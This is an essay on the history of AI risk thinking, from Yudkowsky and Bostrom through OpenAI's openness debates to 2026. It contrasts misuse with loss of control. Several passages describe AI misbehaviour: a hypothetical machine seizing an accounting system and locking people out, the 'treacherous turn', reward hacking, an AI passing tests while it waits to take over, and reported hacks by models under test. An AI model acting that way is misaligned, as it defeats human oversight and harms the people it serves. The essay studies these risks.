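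Neither category covers a person who builds a harmful machine on purpose and succeeds. If a general orders an AI to keep him in power for life and it does, the AI has done what he wanted, and only other people would call the result a failure. Yudkowsky's definition of philosophical failure, building something that does not benefit humanity, could perhaps cover the general, but the communist example concerns people who meant well. The distinction was a tool for programmers examining their own work, so it barely covered programmers whom others would need to stop.

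### What programmers owe everyone else

Yudkowsky considered that programmers might act in their own interest, and wanted to remove their privileges. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a machine that is not a tool and, once mature, treats a programmer's request like anyone else's. Yudkowsky expected it to correct its makers' moral errors as well as their coding mistakes. He therefore disliked talk of "controlling" AIs, which he called the "adversarial attitude". He thought that if a machine no longer wanted to be friendly, its makers had already lost.

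In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a specific goal for a superintelligent machine, humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. He explained the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would grant his request without giving him the diamond he wants.

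The machine would make such corrections for everybody and act where the corrected wishes strongly agree. Yudkowsky first suggested that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, but within days he decided that this was not a good initial rule. He meant the scheme as a starting point, which could be replaced if humanity's better-informed wishes favored something else.

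This goal would also deprive a selfish programmer of his reward. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Other people would not advise the programmers to listen to Dennis, and nobody could gain the world by recommending himself, because Yudkowsky would delete each adviser's name from his own advice before considering it. Any rule that survived this test would have to give everybody some weight. Programmers would also have less reason to fight over the first machine if none of them could use it to impose his own politics.

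Yudkowsky wrote that if the programmers changed a running system because they disliked its conclusions, they would in effect be taking over the world, "one of many ways for seed AI programmers to be jerks". They could stop the project but not redirect it, since "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The theory might also call for a "Last Judge", an outsider who would look at the expected result and answer only yes or no. If the programmers disliked the result, they could perhaps try two alternatives. Choosing among three options gives a programmer about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58).

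These rules bind only people who accept them. Yudkowsky tested the proposal by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who could solve the technical problem and who, he supposed, would also be cautious enough to doubt their own morality. They would ask what advice to give an American atheist in the same position, realise that he would not accept "follow the Qur'an", and arrive at something like Yudkowsky's plan. He then asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight about after "we filter out all the AI projects run by Dennises". But people who worry about misuse are worried about a capable, selfish Dennis, and Yudkowsky never said who would do the filtering.

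Yudkowsky's readers kept asking how they would know if someone imposed personal values on a Friendly AI. *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, a list of proposed questions from the community around the institute, includes whether the work should be open source, so that outsiders could see that nobody was hijacking it to become "Supreme Emperor of the Universe". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post, Yudkowsky sounds exasperated at having to repeat that programmers should not impress their personal values on a Friendly AI, but this did not tell readers how they would know if someone did.

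Yudkowsky had little faith in outside supervision. In 2001 he predicted that legislators would choose rules that sounded convincing but would not work, such as unbreakable versions of Asimov's laws. He preferred to trust the tendency of the brightest researchers to have the most advanced projects. He also rejected Joy's proposal of relinquishment because he thought there was no "we" capable of it. If the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving until a defiant government could build it, and eventually "a lone hacker in a basement" could too. Kurzweil had made a similar objection, but he feared what outlaws would do with dangerous knowledge. Yudkowsky worried that outlaws would be less likely to have thought about making the machine friendly.

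### Hibbard's corporations and Hanson's race

Hibbard raised the strongest objection of these years in May 2003, and Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), quotes it at length. Hibbard argued that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would build the most powerful AIs, on computers costing $5 billion rather than $5,000. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone else, through an agency that monitored AI development and enforced rules. He expected the dangerous AIs to be those able to develop "close personal relations with huge numbers of people", a fair description of the chatbots that companies released about twenty years later.

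Yudkowsky answered, "There are few people who want to destroy the world on purpose." He argued that anyone who tried to build profit or military power into a superintelligence did not understand the problem and would probably destroy the world by accident. People who fought over the machine's values, he said, were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He conceded that powerful programs without the capacity for rapid self-improvement might raise the conflicts Hibbard described, but these were not the AIs he worried about, and he was willing to leave them to ordinary politics.

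He then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics and rejected all of them. Three of them were that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that their power depends on the computers behind them because everyone has about the same theory, and that no AI suddenly pulls ahead by improving itself. The other three were that it is easy to give a machine whatever values one likes, that officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe, and that a project's conflict of interest with the public matters more than its competence.

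The list shows that the two men disagreed mainly about how AI would develop, and much less about human nature. If AIs are tools that anyone can direct and that improve together, the main danger is the corporations and governments that worried Hibbard. If a single AI can race ahead and nobody knows how to give it values, it matters little who owns it. But AIs might also improve gradually in the hands of a few rich organisations, as Hibbard expected, and still be hard to direct and inspect, as Yudkowsky expected. Both dangers would then be serious at once, and this has been roughly the situation up to 2026.

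Yudkowsky's weakest argument was a moral one. He called the making of a Friendly AI "a high and beautiful sorcery" and found it hard to believe that anyone able to learn it would use it for something "so small and mean". History offers little support for this, since capable scientists have built chemical and biological weapons for bad governments, some of them enthusiastically. Understanding human values well enough to give them to a machine might improve a person, but Yudkowsky gave no evidence that it would. A team might also work out how to give a machine any goal at all without needing that understanding, and its employer could then choose the goal.

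The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in 2008, in an exchange of posts with Yudkowsky on a shared blog. He doubted that one small project would outgrow the rest of the world, and he expected many competing machines within an economy. In a post called "Total Tech Wars", he warned that any new technology can look like a war if people believe the other side will stop at nothing, and that such beliefs are self-fulfilling. People who are convinced that the first superintelligence will decide everything have a reason to be secretive and to treat other projects as enemies, even if they are kind. This danger is structural because it arises from what competitors believe about each other. Yudkowsky's commitment to a machine that favoured no one was a partial answer, since it would reassure rivals only if they trusted him to keep it and to get the design right.

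Hanson supported Yudkowsky on how much people worry about villains. In another post, "The Bad Guy Bias", he discussed evidence that people pay more attention to intended harm than to unintended harm, and suggested that this would distort their thinking about the future too.

### The AAAI panel

Mainstream AI researchers reversed Yudkowsky's priorities when they looked at the subject. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. One group considered the pace of progress and whether people could lose control of AI, another considered nearer-term disruptions, and a third considered legal and ethical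 questions.

The chairs' interim report, published that August, records that the panel was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. It still recommends more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The report barely explains why the panel was sceptical, so it is more useful as a record of expert opinion than as an answer to Yudkowsky's argument.

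The researchers worried more about misuse. John Markoff (2009), reporting on the meeting for the *New York Times* in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, wrote that they paid particular attention to criminals, who might exploit AI systems as soon as these existed. A fraudster might use a speech synthesiser to pass as a human, for example, or a program might mine smartphones for personal information. These were good forecasts, but they concern much weaker machines than Yudkowsky's and don't help much in judging whether anyone could direct a superintelligence.

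By 2009 two communities had each considered both dangers but concentrated on different ones, largely because they had different machines in mind. The panel's research proposal would have served both, because methods for verifying what a program will do can reveal a deliberately hidden instruction as well as an unintended flaw.

### Bostrom's two agency problems

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom brought the two dangers into one framework but gave them very unequal space. He first argued that catastrophe is the likely default. A very intelligent machine could in principle have almost any final goal, so it need not share human values. Whatever its goal, it will usually have reason to avoid being switched off, keep its goal from being changed, and acquire more resources. For example, a machine built only to make paperclips would resist correction because it would make fewer paperclips once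 corrected.

Bostrom then asked whether the people behind a project could get what they wanted from it. He saw two principal-agent problems, the economists' term for cases where one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ. A project's sponsors have to make sure that its developers act in the sponsors' interests, and the project has to make sure that the superintelligence acts in the project's interests. He called the second problem "the control problem".

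Suppose a shipping company pays a laboratory to build a superintelligence that will run its fleet and maximise its profits. The developers are loyal, and auditors approve every line of code. The developers define the machine's goal as maximising the profit figure in the company's accounts. The machine does well in testing. Once it is powerful enough, it seizes the accounting system, enters an enormous profit, and locks everyone out, because anyone who corrected the figure would lower it. Ensuring that the developers were loyal did not solve the control problem.

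Now suppose the laboratory has found a reliable way to make the machine follow its instructions. The chief programmer secretly adds an instruction that her orders override everyone else's. The machine obeys her perfectly, and by the end of the month she owns the company and is negotiating with governments. The sponsors have lost everything to a human being, even though the technical part of the control problem was solved.

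The two cases need different precautions. A second programmer who reviewed the code might have found the secret instruction, but would probably have approved the profit figure because it looked sensible. Testing might also have missed the danger. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak because doing so serves its purposes, then acts differently once nobody can stop it.

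Bostrom spent only a page or so on the problem between sponsors and developers. He considered it serious but familiar, since employers already deal with disloyal staff through background checks, version control for software, and independent monitors. He thought the control problem would need new techniques. In two of the book's fifteen chapters he argues that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous, and four more are largely about controlling one. Those four cover ways to limit what the machine can do and choose its goals, and designs ranging from an "oracle" that only answers questions to a "sovereign" that acts on its own. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is prominent among the proposals for the machine's goals.

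The control problem's novelty is a fair reason to give it more pages, but the other problem may be less familiar than Bostrom suggested. Employees are kept honest partly by background checks and audits, but an embezzler also has to fear that the police will investigate, the courts will convict and the bank will reverse the transfer. A programmer who has stolen a working superintelligence may not need to fear any of these. Sponsors would therefore have to prevent every such theft, and few employers have ever prevented all theft by their staff.

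Both problems also take the sponsors' wishes as given. Suppose the shipping company's developers are loyal and its machine does exactly as it should, but its directors order the machine to ruin their competitors, blackmail the regulators and make the company permanently rich. No agent has betrayed a principal, so neither problem has occurred, yet everyone outside the company is at its mercy. Wiener feared that rulers would use machines this way, and Bostrom himself had listed the danger in 2002 as a regime run by the owners of the first superintelligence.

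Bostrom also addressed human misuse in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his chapter on oracles and similar designs, he warned that an oracle working exactly as intended would still give its operator immense power, which the operator might hold illegitimately or use against the common good. In other chapters he asked whether one project could gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, what might happen if many projects succeeded at once, and how a race could tempt competitors to neglect safety. Human conflict therefore takes up a good deal of the book, although the term "the control problem" does not suggest it. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander drew on the book's argument about machines when he criticised OpenAI's founders for worrying about the wrong people getting AI.

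For the directors, Bostrom's main remedy was a moral rule, the "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that companies could start by promising to share any profits above a threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, with everyone on earth. An early promise would cost a company little, because such profits would still seem very unlikely. If the profits did arrive, the company would owe far more, and it might be too powerful for anyone to make it pay.

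## The founding of OpenAI and the "Dr. Evil" question, 2015

Bostrom wanted companies to promise to share the profits of superintelligence. In December 2015 a group of Silicon Valley investors and engineers went further and promised to share the technology itself. Their new non-profit laboratory, OpenAI, wrote in its founding statement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and distributed as broadly and evenly as possible (OpenAI, 2015). The co-chairs were Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Backers pledged $1 billion, and the laboratory said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work.

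The statement warned that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly". This covers both loss of control and misuse, but doesn't say which the plan was meant to prevent. The founders' emails are clearer. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many that became public after Musk sued the company. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that people almost certainly could not stop AI development, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. A month later he proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wrote in February 2016 that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

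The founders therefore mainly feared misuse by a monopolist. If one company held the only powerful AI, whoever controlled that company could dominate everyone else, and the obvious remedy was to prevent a monopoly.

In private, the founders attached conditions to this remedy. Altman expected to keep discussing which work to release, and in November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website as saying that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version now on the site omits "safely".

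### Levy's question

The technology journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman for OpenAI's launch. Scott Alexander quoted the main exchanges a few days later in *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. Musk said he wanted many AIs rather than a few. Altman did not want "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said everyone would be able to use it, not just Google. He mentioned no exceptions: "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

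Levy then asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that humanity keeps its villains in check because most people are good, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI far more powerful than anything else would be worse. If it "goes off the rails or if Dr. Evil gets that one thing", he said, nothing could counteract it.

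Altman thus offered a large number of other AIs as a single remedy for both dangers. It might work for both, but under different conditions. To stop Dr. Evil, the good users need enough warning, and defence must not be much harder than attack. If Dr. Evil releases an engineered virus, a thousand well-meaning people with equally good AIs may still need months to make a vaccine. To stop an AI that is out of control, the other AIs must themselves be under control, which is in doubt.

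Bostrom raised this second difficulty in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. AIs built from the same template might all have the same flaw, and openness makes this more likely because laboratories can reuse each other's code. He also pointed out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

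Musk focused more consistently on misuse. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), a September interview, he said he worried less that an AI would act on its own from the start than that someone might use it badly, or steal it and use it badly. He also hoped for a fast link between brains and computers. If anyone who wanted a link could have one, he said, "then we solve the control problem as well", because people would collectively be the AI and would not have to fear an "evil dictator AI". But a faster connection to a superintelligence wouldn't by itself solve the control problem in Bostrom's sense.

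### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander's reply begins with a parable in which some far-sighted people in 1920 worry that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb because uranium is scarce. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, but that will destroy a hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. They send the instructions to every household in the world. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

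Alexander complained that Levy and the founders kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, "as if it were a microwave". He wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to use one, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any usable control over the first superintelligence was more than people had a right to expect.

He thought the important race was between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral means no harm but wants to finish first. Skipping the tests gives him a time advantage, so Dr. Good's best hope is that the most capable researchers join her and give her a lead. If she publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it, run it on his supercomputer and skip the tests, and the most careless person in the world then determines how fast everyone moves.

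Bostrom's paper later explained how a lead could make AI development safer. A method of control might take six months to build and test once the rest of the AI is ready, or it might make the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer far ahead of its rivals can accept this, but in a close race, one that does may lose the lead to someone less careful.

Alexander's argument depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control, which together give four cases. He was most afraid of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI as clever as a cow on 1 January is building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

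| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress is slow** | Openness helps. Many people have roughly equal AIs, so nobody can dominate the rest by owning the only one. | Alexander did not discuss this case separately. Openness would spread flawed systems, but people would have time to find the flaws, and outsiders could help. |
| **Progress is fast** | Openness helps Dr. Evil, whose obedient AI could defeat a government before it had time to respond. | Openness helps Dr. Amoral. He builds first, and neither he nor anyone else controls the result. |

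Openness is clearly the better policy only if AI progress is slow and AI is easy to control. A version of the essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, explicitly states that Alexander expected progress to be fast and control to be difficult.

He makes his main concession in the case where progress is fast and control is easy. If AIs could quickly become more powerful than the US military "while still remaining well-behaved", he wrote, people would have to worry about Dr. Evil after all, but they would then have another reason not to give Dr. Evil their research. Fear of misuse can therefore support publishing the research, if the worry is a monopolist, or keeping it secret, if the worry is a criminal with a fast computer.

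Alexander was less convincing about monopoly. He expected governments to break up any company that grew too powerful, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. If Google secretly became stronger than the government and took over the world, he wrote, that would be "Fine", at least compared with human extinction. But antitrust law works only while the government is stronger than the company, and a company that ruled the world might never have to give up power. How much his comparison should count against openness depends on how likely extinction is, and Alexander argued for that danger without estimating its probability.

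Within eight months, a summary of the dispute had left out part of his point. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) sought a compromise between people who feared concentrated power and people who feared that open-sourcing would lead to "misuse". That word does not cover Dr. Amoral, who intends to build something useful but builds something nobody can control.

### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and linked to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and to Ilya Sutskever, its research director. Sutskever replied that the article "is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario".

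The thread clearly shows that he was answering "Should AI Be Open?", but a reader of OpenAI's own account could easily miss this. The main text of OpenAI's post (2024) quotes only the second half of the email, as evidence that Musk had agreed to less openness. A transcript by sdan (2024) of the emails released that March also includes the forwarded link and the first half.

In the first half, Sutskever condensed Alexander's argument that if AI improves very suddenly and making it safe takes extra work, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easier for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. The word "unscrupulous" suggests Dr. Evil more than Dr. Amoral. But the harm comes from the AI being unsafe, whatever its builder wants, so this is a warning about loss of control. A laboratory that took the word literally and screened people for bad intentions would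 let through a well-meaning builder in a hurry.

Sutskever accepted Alexander's recommendation but postponed it, without saying that a hard takeoff was unlikely or that control would be easy. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the laboratory's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup."

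Three weeks earlier, the founders had told Levy that openness would protect the world from a monopoly. Under Sutskever's plan, OpenAI might one day hold the most powerful AI and decide how to share its benefits, so everyone else would have to trust OpenAI instead of Google. Bostrom's paper identified the same problem. A laboratory that publishes early and closes later could avoid much of the danger of a close race, but a policy of openness that it can reverse is not a credible promise to share.

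In March 2016, a fact-checker from *Wired* asked Brockman about OpenAI's plans. He tried to keep both ideas, answering that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". But if OpenAI withheld its best work, the other agents would no longer match its capabilities.

### OpenAI becomes less open

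On an early mission page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected to have formal processes for withholding technology that raised safety concerns. In 2019 it released its text-writing program GPT-2 in stages. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on how to govern the sharing of AI research, begins its account of what led to this decision with the malicious use of AI. The best-known early case in which OpenAI held back a model was therefore about people who might use it to produce fake news or spam, not about the model escaping human control.

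Competition gave OpenAI other reasons to be less open. In January 2018 someone whose name is missing from the released emails told Musk that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research. In an October 2022 email that became public through Musk's lawsuit, Altman suggested to the board that OpenAI release a small model that people could run at home (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". In 2015 Altman had wanted openness to spread power, but he proposed this release partly to keep competitors out.

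The founders had feared that Google could gain dictatorial power, and they also came to fear one another. In 2017, according to OpenAI, Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a planned for-profit company, and the others refused. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Brockman and Sutskever warning him against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

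According to Willison, by early 2025 Altman thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights, though he said not everyone at the company agreed. Weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. That August, after a delay over security concerns, OpenAI released two open-weight language models called gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. In the models' documentation, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain them to cause harm and that it could not then revoke access.

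When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, he testified that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that his lawyer accused OpenAI's leaders of failing to open-source their technology or to prioritise safety. Alexander had argued that, for the most powerful systems, open-sourcing conflicts with safety. The jury rejected Musk's claims without ruling on their merits, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

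### Open weights in 2026

The dispute resumed that July, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged Washington not to restrict open models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies that signed it, including OpenAI, which joined late. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's business still depended on closed models.

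The letter's main arguments resemble those Musk and Altman had given Levy. It argues that open weights would keep the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands" and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It also argues that closed models can be misused or can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, so it again offers openness as a remedy for both dangers.

Dario Amodei, the head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, did not sign. In a reply published by Anthropic, he said he had never advocated a ban on open weights. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and he thought open weights were irrelevant to this because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. His second concern combined cyberattacks, biological attacks and "serious alignment problems", and he proposed mandatory testing for all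 three in every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, since an AI might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence took years. If he is right about biology, Altman's answer to Levy fails for biological attacks even if nearly everyone is good.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) names a closed OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as one of two events that made the debate urgent. Willison described that month's cyberattacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models under test as accidental. A ban on open weights would not have prevented those attacks.

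Alexander returned to the subject in August, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. This time he named both dangers, writing that nobody can permanently align an open model against "human misuse (eg terrorism) or loss of control (eg AI turning against humans)", because anyone can download and retrain it. But he was neutral about open weights and did not want to spend political effort on a ban.

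On loss of control, he argued that closed models were about six months ahead of open ones, so if companies had learned to align theirs, they would have six months to prepare for a dangerous open one. He added that nobody yet knew how to align AI, so hobbyists weren't making a safe situation dangerous. He found misuse more troubling but expected warning signs. AI would make a terrorist twice as effective before it made him a thousand times as effective, and governments would react to the first deaths. A superintelligence planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it could win, so people had to prepare for that in advance. He conceded that because bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

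In a closing note, Alexander explained why he had objected to OpenAI's original plan. He and others had assumed that AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had one could become "their own frontier lab". They did not know how much would depend on computing power and training. People who download a model today, he wrote, can use it but not improve it. The 2018 email to Musk had made much the same point, that advances in algorithms are "inert without the scale to also make them scary". For open models at least, Alexander had come close to the case he left out in 2015, in which progress is slow enough to give warning and control is hard.

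His new position depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones and how much hardware it takes to improve an open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lead at about four months, which is too short for a safety method that takes six months to build, as in Bostrom's example. AI is also starting to help improve AI. Willison notes that Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a small model that used K3's architecture. A group of 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on 28 July to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed, and so did Sutskever, who had left OpenAI. If open models can do enough of this research, someone with a great deal of hardware could use one to build a more powerful and unsafe AI, much as Sutskever warned in 2016.

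## How research divided into accidents and misuse, and the first objections

Some months before Levy asked OpenAI's founders about Dr. Evil, researchers had begun to list protection against attackers and control of the machine as separate subjects. One such list, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), drew on suggestions from attendees of a 2015 conference on the future of AI. *AI Magazine* first printed it in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter supporting it.

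The computer science part of the list divides the work by how a system might fail. Verification means checking that engineers built the system correctly, and validity means checking that they built the right system. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible might empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Security means preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", and control means keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

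This definition of security covers hackers, but it leaves out a dictator who runs his own AI, because he is an authorised party. Russell and colleagues came closest to this case under law and ethics, where they asked whether autonomous weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists". So in 2015 misuse fell partly to computer security experts and partly to lawyers and ethicists.

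For more powerful systems, the list distinguishes less sharply between security and control. If engineers could not solve the control problem, they might need to keep an AI in a secure "container", and security experts would have to defend against attacks from inside the system as well as from outside. This is sensible engineering, because the same barriers may have to stop both thieves and the AI. The list is also broad by design. It describes its entries as examples and calls for help from economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. Its acknowledgments include Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about corporations and governments twelve years earlier.

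### Yampolskiy's eight routes

In November of the same year, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted the ways an AI could become dangerous by what made it dangerous and whether this happened before or after its makers put it to use (*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, 2015). The combinations give eight routes, with examples ranging from the ordinary to the very strange.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
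|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | A saboteur alters the software | Designers give the AI goals that conflict with human values | People receive an unfriendly AI in a signal from aliens | A self-improving AI stops following its built-in rules |
| **After deployment** | A hacker reverses the goal of an AI that was looking for a cure for cancer, so it tries to cause cancer | A user gives a badly thought-out command | A cosmic ray changes the one bit that kept the AI friendly | An AI passes every test for years while it waits to take over |

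Yampolskiy thought that most safety researchers were studying poor design, and that deliberate malevolence was the more important problem. Someone who builds a dangerous AI on purpose can include every flaw that a careless designer might introduce. He also thought this danger was harder for sceptics to dismiss, because they could argue that a future system might lack a particular flaw, but not that a weapon might be harmless. He repeated in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that an AI "made malevolent on purpose" was the hardest kind to defend against.

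His first argument shows that the worst deliberate disaster is at least as bad as the worst mistake, but not that it is as likely. Careless designers may greatly outnumber murderous ones, as Yudkowsky had argued. The argument also assumes that a malicious designer can make an advanced AI do what he wants. If nobody can, his malice adds little to the danger any other builder creates.

Yampolskiy had difficulty classifying cases where people disagree about what counts as harm. He imagined the Islamic State building an AI that correctly enforces sharia law, and the West building one that correctly enforces liberal democracy. Each side would consider the other's machine malevolent. He listed this case under design mistakes, although neither designer had made a mistake. He also wanted the deliberate creation of malevolent AI to be a crime, but noted that it would be hard to distinguish malevolent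 AI from systems that were just better weapons.

The table has no place for harm from competition between several builders. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published risks, still used it as the starting point for its own classification by cause, partly because it was simple and often cited.

### Accidents, without superintelligence

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed a separate research programme on accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of AI systems in real use. Dario Amodei, then at Google, wrote it with five other researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They chose five problems that researchers could start testing immediately, and illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot.

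Two of the problems come from a badly chosen objective. The robot may knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster, which is a negative side effect. Or it may switch off its vision so that it sees no mess, which is reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the job. A third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the designers know what they want but cannot check the robot's work often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object. The remaining two problems concern learning. The robot should not experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

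The paper suggests possible solutions and points out their weaknesses. One way to limit side effects is to penalise the robot for any difference between the world's current and initial states, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything too. Another is to penalise "empowerment", which measures in bits how much information the agent's choice of action could carry about what happens next. An agent that can only press or not press a button has two choices, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the measure would treat it as almost powerless even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes.

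Amodei and colleagues left out superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They expected the same basic problems to become more important as AI improved, so a solution for the cleaning robot might later help with something much more capable. This was a good way to interest machine learning researchers, who could run experiments on these problems without deciding whether they believed Bostrom. But a cleaning robot's owners can eventually unplug it, and loss of control, the part of the older argument that had frightened people most, almost disappeared from the definition. The paper only briefly mentions research on machines that resist being switched off.

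The paper also sets aside privacy, fairness, security and "abuse", which it describes as important related problems. A footnote distinguishes the last two. A criminal who fools a face recognition system is attacking somebody else's AI, which is a security problem, while one who trains an AI to break into websites is using his own, which is abuse. The paper therefore mentioned both accidents and abuse, the pair Drexler had used thirty years earlier, but only accidents got a research programme.

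Amodei and colleagues remarked that in public discussion, people often used "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, a definition that excluded misuse. As *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out, the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge each other's research.

Funding probably strengthened this boundary. According to an abstract of Open Philanthropy's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the grant-maker already listed intentional misuse and catastrophic accidents as separate risks. In May 2016, a month before the accidents paper appeared, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that AI would be one of Open Philanthropy's major priorities that year. Open Philanthropy connected the technical problems that people could usefully work on with "accident risks", and treated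 strategy and policy as a separate kind of work. Its general page on the subject, also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects" as possible dangers but mentions technical research only in connection with accidents, which left it unclear where a computer scientist should send a technical idea for preventing misuse.

The mention of societal effects shows that some people already wanted a third category. Daniel Dewey, who wrote the 2015 list with two others, discussed "strategic risks" in his talk *Potential risks from advanced AI*. He meant the ways governments and other powerful actors might react to the prospect of transformative AI, and he thought his audience had paid too little attention to them.

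### Whether to say "AI accidents"

In about 2017 Lee Sharkey proposed in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people worried about superintelligence should adopt the word "accident" too. Sharkey objected to the term "AI risk" because it can refer to any danger from AI, but the safety community often used it to mean a catastrophe that nobody intended. Sceptics who rejected "AI risk" in this narrow sense then seemed to disagree with the safety community about everything, although they worried about crashes and biased software as much as anyone.

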